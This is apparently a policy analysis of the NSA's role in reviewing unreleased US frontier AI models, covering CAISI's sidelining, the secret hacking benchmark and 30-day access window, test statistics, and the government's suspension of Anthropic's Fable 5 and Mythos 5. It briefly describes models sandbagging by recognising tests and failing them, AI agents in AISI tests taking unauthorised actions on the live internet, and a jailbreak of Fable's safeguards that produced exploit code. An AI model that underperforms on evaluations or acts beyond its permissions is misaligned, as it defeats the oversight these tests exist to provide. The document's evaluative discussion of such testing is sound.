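After the OpenAI arrest, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cited researchers who wanted tighter limits on which employees can access sensitive information. Such limits would have made what Ding did harder. They protect less against a microphone in an executives' meeting room, where people discuss secrets freely because everyone present is allowed to hear them.

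### What protection costs

Strict vetting can shut out foreign researchers, on whom American AI depends. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38 per cent of the top researchers working in the United States had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The US government generally gives security clearances only to citizens, so a company that required them for work on its best models would lose many of its strongest candidates.

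Suspicion can drive people away even without a formal ban. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that critics accused of singling out scientists of Chinese descent. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 of these scientists at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023) and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers. Security systems cannot stop a researcher who gives up and moves to Beijing from taking years of experience along.

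Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing. If only 30 people may know how a model was trained, no one else can notice a dangerous shortcut. Monitoring for spies may also catch whistleblowers, because an employee copying files looks much the same in the logs whether the files are for a foreign service or a regulator. RAND presents its 2026 levels for protecting research as a way to judge how much security a given secret needs, not as a demand that companies lock up everything. A company could follow that approach by closely guarding its weights and most valuable methods while publishing its safety tests.

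Close ties also give an agency influence over a private company. The NSA already buys models and decides which unreleased ones need scrutiny. If it also supplies warnings and helps choose staff, executives may find it hard to refuse a request even when nobody threatens them. A flaw found in widely used software during a joint attack exercise could also bypass the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and stay secret if the agency and the company had agreed to keep the results confidential.

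Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering more direct control over AI research on cryptography. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the possible rules included security clearances for people doing sensitive work and giving the agency a first look at significant findings. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the NSA denied slowing the technology down but did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research. The help with vetting in NSPM-11 is voluntary, but a clearance requirement would make vetting a condition of employment and keep most foreign researchers out of the field.

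## Why was the NSA, and not a civilian body, given the deciding role in US model review?

Trump gave no reason in Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA director decide which models count as covered frontier models. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's Mythos had made hacking the government's main worry about new models, that hacking is the NSA's speciality, and that the civilian office that tested new models was politically weak at the time. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have taken sides in the dispute.

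### Testing began at the Commerce Department

The civilian office was the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in the Commerce Department after a 2023 executive order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests. The institute still published some results, including those from joint tests with its British counterpart of OpenAI's o1 and a Claude model in late 2024.

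In November 2024 the institute brought in other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories among the first members. The civilian institute chaired the taskforce, whose members were to design tests and assess risks together, from nuclear and biological weapons to hacking. So the NSA was helping to test models 18 months before Trump gave its director the deciding role.

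Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. His department told CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and to develop tests with partners including the intelligence agencies.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their existing agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allowed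 tests on classified systems. CAISI therefore already had much of what Trump would order other agencies to build a month later.

### The contest of May 2026

CAISI removed the announcement from its website after three days. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff were given no reason for the instruction to remove it.

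Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had proposed a large centre for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described a dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides that one person called a "knife fight". Commerce officials argued that if intelligence agencies did the testing, companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would see the testing as a weapon. A third group, close to the industry, worried that any regulation would slow American companies.

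Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to models that could hack, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. About a week later, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported that the NSA might handle classified testing, which suggested that the White House preferred the intelligence agencies to lead.

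Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, saying he worried that it could dull America's edge in AI. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly objected. Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences from the May draft:

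- The government would get a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, instead of up to 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14.
- The agencies designing the tests would consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. The draft had named only the NIST director.

The Next Web reported that the draft would also have given CAISI a formal mandate. BGR's comparison is more specific and does not mention the loss of that mandate, so the NSA's role was probably settled before Trump cancelled the signing. The industry's allies got a shorter review but did not change who decides.

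The signed text in the Federal Register requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to consult Commerce when they design the tests and the voluntary framework. But when the NSA director determines which models qualify, he is required to consult only the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. That list doesn't include Commerce or its standards institute, NIST, so the office responsible for those 40 evaluations has no guaranteed say in the decision.

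CAISI was poorly placed to fight for a larger role. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director, Chris Fall, had only just started when the dispute broke out. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, and no law obliged anyone in government or industry to listen to it.

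### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models while the government implemented the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, but she did not address the reported halt.

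A pause in publishing details about hacking would be reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, and the government had not yet decided which results to classify. But these reasons would not justify holding back every report on every model.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked the two officials to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish its research where possible. He pointed to CAISI's reports warning American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

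CAISI has started publishing again. NIST lists an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, as well as joint work with Britain's AISI and draft guidance on testing. An evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model is easier to publish than one of an unreleased American model, because it reveals no American company's secrets. The GLM-5.3 evaluation is therefore weak evidence that CAISI may publish evaluations of unreleased American models.

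CAISI also lost another director when Fall left in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). Johnson nevertheless described the office as one of the White House's main ways of judging whether a model's abilities were really new.

### The intelligence director takes over AI policy

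Officials continued to quarrel over who ran AI policy after the NSA was given the deciding role. By mid-June, Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough, according to sources cited in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The White House said the two sides were working closely together.

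On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the DNI, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that would coordinate federal AI policy and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), named members from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office, but none from Commerce. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that Clayton would now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which are well outside a DNI's usual work.

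Trump may have chosen Clayton to lead AI policy because he wanted an experienced regulator more than a spy chief. Clayton was new to intelligence. According to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), he took office on 3 August after serving as a federal prosecutor and as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The appointment also looks like a victory for the intelligence agencies, since the official who oversees them now leads policy on an industry whose products they want. It did not create the testing centre that Cairncross had proposed, and the order still leaves the decision on each model to the NSA director.

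### The case for the NSA

The NSA has a strong claim to test models for hacking ability because its own staff break into networks. They can tell whether a model's attack would work against a well-defended target or only in an exercise. The agency's red teams had also tried Mythos on classified American networks.

CAISI's public record on hacking is thinner. Transformer reported that CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Yet the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that Britain's AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately. AISI is also a civilian body but has almost six times CAISI's funding, so the comparison suggests that CAISI lacked money, not that civilians cannot do the work.

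The NSA also has classified information that would improve the tests. For example, it might know that a foreign service has tried for two years to get past a certain military firewall and failed. A model that got past it in an afternoon would clearly be dangerous, but only a tester with a security clearance could set that task, and the NSA has many cleared staff.

These are good reasons for the NSA to take part, but not for its director to decide. Under TRAINS, NSA experts could contribute their knowledge to tests led by a civilian office, and CAISI's agreements already allowed for classified work. A civilian evaluator can also stop developers from training their models on the test answers by keeping its questions private, without classifying them.

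Secure computers are a weaker argument for choosing the NSA. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had not set aside enough money for facilities to house the newest chips, and ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. Testing one model takes much less computing than serving thousands of analysts, so the shortage need not stop the NSA from testing models. But CAISI could presumably use a secure cloud too.

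*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, points out weaknesses in the NSA's partners in the review. It says that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks outside banking. It adds that the NSA also went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025. If the partners are weak, the NSA will do more of the work and fewer people will be able to question its conclusions.

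### The case for a civilian evaluator

A civilian body can publish its findings, so that a hospital choosing between two models can compare their security and other researchers can check the work for mistakes. The NSA's tests are classified. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government has not released even the voluntary framework it completed on 3 August. However, the events of June showed that the openness of CAISI, the civilian body, depends on the White House. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would establish CAISI in law and give it up to $20 million, which would make it harder to push aside.

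Commerce's argument about trust has held up less well. A German carmaker might reasonably hesitate to rely on a model that an American spy agency had for a month before anyone else, but there are no public figures showing that customers have left for this reason. Commerce itself harmed foreign customers more directly on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

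The prediction that companies would refuse to cooperate also looks too strong. Anthropic had let the NSA's red teams use Mythos, and in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke of many conversations with developers. Defense One reported that he did not say whether any had handed over an unreleased model, so the prediction could still prove right for some companies.

Hacking is only one of the dangers that AI models pose. Under the executive order, a model that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The NSA does not specialise in chemistry or biology, whereas TRAINS includes the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

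In October CAISI's partnership with Scale AI produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Correct answers do not prove that a beginner could make a weapon, and Scale has a commercial interest because it sells testing services. But the results are public evidence about a danger that the NSA's review does not cover, and they are the best reason to keep a civilian evaluator.

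Unlike a civilian evaluator, the NSA also has a use for the models as weapons. It was reportedly trying out Mythos on foreign networks the same summer its director became the judge of new models. If developers give the NSA versions without safeguards, as they often do for CAISI, the agency gets a better hacking tool than any customer can buy. It could gain from setting the threshold low, which would bring it more models early, and from a delay that kept a model from the people it spies on, who might use it to repair their defences.

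There is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on either motive. The order requires the framework to include rules on how the government may use the models, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those rules forbid spying. The conflict of interest is not entirely new, since evaluators from other agencies could already join CAISI's tests. Commerce also has a conflict, because its main purpose is economic growth, which gives it a reason to want American models on sale quickly.

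### Sharing the work

Uren, Himes and Budd all wanted both the NSA and a civilian body involved. Uren argued that no single agency has all the expertise needed to review models. The NSA could run the secret hacking tests, while CAISI could work with the scientific agencies to test for chemical and biological dangers and publish as much as it safely could.

The present arrangement is partly like this, because CAISI still leads the unclassified evaluations. But only hacking ability can make a model a covered frontier model. If CAISI found a model dangerous in some other way, Trump's order would not require anyone to act. Companies could also face two sets of testers with different demands. Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, but the order doesn't name an agency for developers to deal with, only "the Federal Government".

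The NSA's judgement also lacks an outside check. The agency helps write the standard, and its director then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in research centres that work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the tests. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

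These centres have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money, but several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to notice a badly designed test, but less free to object if the NSA set the threshold to suit its own operations. CAISI's cleared staff could review the threshold as well, since they answer to a different department.

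## How does the US review of unreleased models work?

The review has two parts. First, the NSA director decides whether a model can hack well enough to count as a covered frontier model, a designation the developer cannot refuse. The developer then chooses whether to let the government and a group of trusted partners use the model before its general release.

Executive Order 14409 outlines the review, but the government has not published its tests or the detailed rules. More information has come from people who attended official briefings and from a lawsuit.

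### What Trump ordered

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) covers the review. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August 2026 to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers score the same way for every model. The NSA might, for example, give each model the same 50 programs with hidden flaws and count how many flaws it finds. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not define that term in any other way, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, so the threshold alone determines which models qualify.

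Trump left the "determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA, among others, but need not follow their advice. It is not quite clear what the director determines, because the preceding sentence in the text mentions both the threshold and the designation of models. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director determines both. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its own model scored.

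Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. This early release is meant to let organisations such as banks and power companies find and fix flaws in their own systems before everyone has the model.

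Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

Government access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. Developers need this protection because an unreleased model is worth stealing and an official who has studied it could later work for a competitor. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details of many models in government systems could attract attackers.

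Trump wrote that nothing in section 3 of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The order provides no appeal against a designation, and under a standard clause it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer who thinks a designation is wrong therefore cannot rely on the order to challenge it.

### The designation and the access

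Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, an American technology policy group, described the difference: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Breaking Defense quoted him in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* on the day Trump signed the order.

Koopman is right about the text, but the NSA needs access to a model to test it. If a developer doesn't disclose a new model, the agency will usually have to wait for its release and then use it as any customer would. In practice, a developer can therefore delay a designation by keeping quiet, but can't prevent one.

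The designation also has few direct consequences. Trump placed no duties on the developer of a covered frontier model. He told CISA to make it easier for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to use such models where appropriate, which could bring the developer customers. If buyers learn of the designation, some might see it as a warning and others as proof of quality.

A developer that refuses access may, under the order, release its model to anyone on any day it likes.

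### An imaginary model, day by day

Suppose a developer is finishing a model called Heron, which finds flaws in common software much faster than the company's last model. The 30-day period comes from the order, and the other periods are invented because the government has not published any.

On day 1 the developer asks whether Heron will be covered and lets the NSA run the classified benchmark. On day 9 the NSA director, after the required consultations, designates Heron a covered frontier model. The developer agrees to give the government access from day 10, and officials start longer tests on a nearly finished version. Meanwhile the two sides choose 40 trusted partners, including a bank, a browser maker and an electricity company. The partners get Heron on day 40 and use it to look for flaws in their own systems. The developer releases Heron to everyone on day 61.

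| | Developer knows | NSA knows | Trusted partners know | Public knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day 1: request** | Its own test results, but not the threshold | What the developer has told it | Nothing | Nothing, unless the developer has announced Heron |
| **Day 9: designation** | That Heron is covered, if officials share this, and perhaps its score | The score and the threshold | Nothing | Nothing |
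| **Days 10–39: government access** | Any findings that officials pass on | How Heron performs in longer tests | That they will get Heron, once the developer tells them | Perhaps that a review is under way |
| **Day 40: early release** | Which problems the partners report | Its own findings and any reports from partners | What Heron can do on their systems, but not its score | That a preview exists, if the developer says so |
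| **Day 61: general release** | How customers use Heron | How Heron compares with other models it has tested | What they have found and repaired | What Heron does in use and what the developer publishes, but not the score |

The public gets Heron 51 days after government access began, because the partners' three weeks come on top of the 30 days.

It is also unclear when the 30 days start. If they began on day 1, when the NSA first ran its tests, the partners could have Heron on day 31 instead of day 40. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticised this gap and proposed that a model be free for release when the time runs out. Officials who wanted a longer restriction would have to name a law that allows it and state their reasons.

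If the developer had refused on day 10, it could have released Heron to everyone that afternoon. The NSA would have known the model had passed the threshold, but nobody would have had to tell the public.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the three had asked to keep running A/B tests without government interference and that the White House had agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different people different versions of a product and compares the results.

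Officials presented the framework to companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But most smaller and open-source developers were left out of the discussions, according to a Semafor report cited in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that even some attendees felt they had received little guidance, while others attributed this to the framework being deliberately unfinished.

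Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites them as saying that a covered frontier model must be closed (its weights are not public), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The second phrase could cover more than hacking, although the order's benchmark covers only hacking.

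During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Officials learn more about the product people will use by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has little time to fix serious problems.

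Axios' sources also said that "employees" would have limited access to a model under review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) took this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a big change, because AI companies use their unreleased models for their own work. But the limit seems more likely to apply to government employees, since Trump asked for protection against insider risk when the government has access.

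### Why open-weight models are missing

Trump's order does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. The exclusion comes from the framework, which also reportedly says that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

The White House has not explained the exclusion of open-source models. On the day officials told developers about it, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that he wanted American open-source models to become the world's first choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. A review could delay these models, so excluding them fits his aim.

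It makes less sense as a security measure. A company that finds criminals using its closed model can change the model or switch it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models.

A voluntary American review would not cover the leading Chinese open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was "never going to be the right tool" for models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Companies join to win the US government's goodwill, which matters much less to Chinese developers. That does not justify leaving out American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's.

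Mitchell's sources said officials might add open models later. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they were allowed to submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

### Who the trusted partners are

The government has not published a list of members of the trusted partner programme or any criteria for membership, which may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. In early August, De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments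 as an unanswered question.

A little more became public through Protect Democracy, an American campaign group that requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. The group sued four government bodies on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

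On 30 October the government refused to release 30 more records but had to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. Officials therefore began clearing partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework.

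The government said it withheld the names because it had derived them from confidential customer lists. This suggests the choice starts with a developer's existing customers. Such lists are likely to include large banks and technology companies but probably not rural hospitals. Trump named rural hospitals among the operators that CISA should help, and CISA might give these hospitals access in some other way.

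The NSA director decides which models are covered, but White House staff seem to have a large influence on what happens next. The customer lists went to Cairncross's office in the White House, not to the NSA. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

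The government also argued that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security, and invoked the exemption for classified information. In August, however, a White House official had suggested to Axios that the framework was unclassified, saying the government need not broadcast information "just because things are unclassified". Officials may have classified the document later, or only parts of it may be classified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

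### How much a score can show

Suppose the NSA has Heron attack a simulated company network ten times, and it breaks in three times. Its true success rate, meaning the share of successes over a very large number of attempts, could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, a range statisticians call a 95 per cent confidence interval. A model with a true rate of 7 per cent would succeed three or more times in ten by luck about 3 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 65 per cent would succeed three or fewer times about as often.

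If the threshold were 50 per cent, the test could not show whether Heron was above or below it. More attempts would narrow the range. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it would be about 21 to 40 per cent, which is clearly below the threshold.

A run of failures is less reassuring than it looks. If Heron fails 30 times in a row, its true rate could still be about 10 per cent, because a model that good would fail 30 times running about 4 per cent of the time:

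0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

An attacker who makes 20 attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, has an 88 per cent chance of getting in at least once if the attempts are independent and the victim does not react. To be similarly confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent, the NSA would need to see about 300 consecutive failures.

Even 300 attempts on one network are weak evidence of how Heron would do on others. Heron might always fail against that network because of one well-configured firewall, but get into most others. A good benchmark therefore needs many different targets as well as many attempts.

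In tests that Britain's AISI described in August, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Nextgov. That is about 8 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 15 per cent. But the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off important safeguards, Nolan reported, so the figure does not show how often they would do this in ordinary use. It also combines results from two models, one of which took 17 of the 19 recorded actions.

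### Tools, budget and effort

A score also depends on how the testers set up the test. If Heron can run programs instead of only writing text, it can try its attack, read the error message and correct its mistake. A scanner that lists the computers on a network saves it further work.

The limit on each attempt also affects what testers find. They usually stop Heron after a set time or amount of computing. If they stop it after an hour, they will miss an attack that takes it a day. A criminal group that expects to steal millions can afford to let it run much longer.

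Testers can also put more or less effort into getting good results from a model. They can rewrite its instructions, have several copies divide the work, or ask an experienced hacker to help when it gets stuck. They also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, as in CAISI's tests.

A low score is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do. A high score is more informative, but it could mislead if testers gave the model passwords or other help that a real attacker would not have. For both reasons, the NSA should record the conditions of each test along with the score, and use the same conditions when it compares models.

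### Why the 30 days matter

The time limit restricts all of this. If one attempt on a simulated network takes a day and the NSA has ten copies of the network, it can make 300 attempts in 30 days. That is just enough to rule out a success rate above 1 per cent on one network, with no time left to install Heron, try better tools or investigate odd results. The agency could run more copies, but it would be harder to add expert staff. The Congressional Research Service listed as a possible gap in the order that the review could be too short to find the risks.

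David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the time limit, saying companies can take part "without delaying new model releases", Breaking Defense reported. Companies need several weeks for their own final checks anyway. A longer review would make defenders wait longer for the model, and more companies might decline to take part.

People also keep finding new uses for a model long after its release, and developers keep changing it. If a company retrains Heron in its third month on sale and the model gets better at hacking, the original score no longer applies. The concession on A/B tests could make such changes harder to track, because the government may have tested only one of several versions in use. The NSA could partly address these problems by retesting important models after release, when it can use them like any customer and the 30-day limit does not apply.

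Hacking tests don't measure whether Heron can help someone design a biological virus or whether it lies to its users about its mistakes. A model that scores below the secret threshold has therefore not passed a general safety test, though buyers could easily think it has.

### Should the threshold stay secret?

A developer that knew the exact tasks could avoid the designation by training its model to fail them while keeping its other hacking skills. A developer that wanted the prestige of a covered model could instead train its model to pass them, even if its other hacking skills were weak. In either case, the score would no longer measure the model's real ability.

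The tasks could also reveal what the NSA knows. A good test might use a flaw that the agency has kept secret, or a copy of a foreign military network that it has broken into. Anyone who read the test would learn about the flaw or the break-in. Campus Technology pointed out that detailed hacking tests could also help attackers measure and improve their own models.

Nobody outside the government can check the threshold or contest a decision. If the NSA used ten attempts where it needed 100, no outsider would notice. If it applied the threshold more strictly to a company that the administration disliked, the company could not prove it. Developers also cannot predict whether their next model will be covered, which makes releases harder to plan. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration how developers could appeal and whether independent experts would take part.

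The reasons for secrecy apply much more to the benchmark's tasks than to the program's rules. Telling developers when the 30 days begin, for example, would not help a hacker. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

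De Mooy also proposes publishing the kinds of ability that lead to a designation. Export controls already work in a similar way, as the government publishes the encryption strengths or processor speeds at which its rules apply but keeps its assessment methods secret. For AI, a simple public threshold is the amount of computing used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in an earlier federal rule. De Mooy accepts that this is only a rough filter, because a developer can add abilities after training with little computing.

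A description in words might work better, such as "breaks into a typical company network without human help in most attempts". A developer could try to keep its model just below that level, but without access to the test tasks it would have to make the model worse at hacking in general or train it to recognise tests and fail them. Making the model worse at hacking would do no harm, and the NSA would need to look for deliberate failure under any rules.

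The tests could also stay secret under the Federation of American Scientists' plan to have government research centres assess them. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the approval process for cloud services. It admits that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and suitable staff.

Much of that work need not take any of the 30 days. The assessors could check the tasks, the number of attempts and the threshold before any model arrives, and afterwards confirm only that the NSA had followed its own method. This would catch a test with too few attempts. It would not tell developers the threshold or let them appeal, so it would work best alongside something like De Mooy's public description.

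The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that it runs a service many people depend on and can repair flaws quickly. A small electricity company could then check whether it qualified and apply, even if it had never been a customer of the developer.

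## Is the review voluntary in practice?

A developer may lawfully decline the review, but a large American company takes a risk if it does. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. The administration acted outside the voluntary framework, which the agencies had not yet finished.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

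Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic had involved the government before the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AISI and other testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

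At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that Lutnick gave the company less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

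Lutnick relied on export control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, with immediate effect. The department has often used this power to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, but he did not say which of these uses the models served. He applied the rule to all foreign nationals, so it covered even a British engineer in Anthropic's own offices.

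The letter contained no detailed reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the one given publicly by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way round Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help someone get a cyber weapon working. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after it refused. InfoQ (2026) reported that he also wrote that the administration wanted Fable back on general release as soon as possible. *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that an unnamed person gave Semafor a further reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5.

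Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

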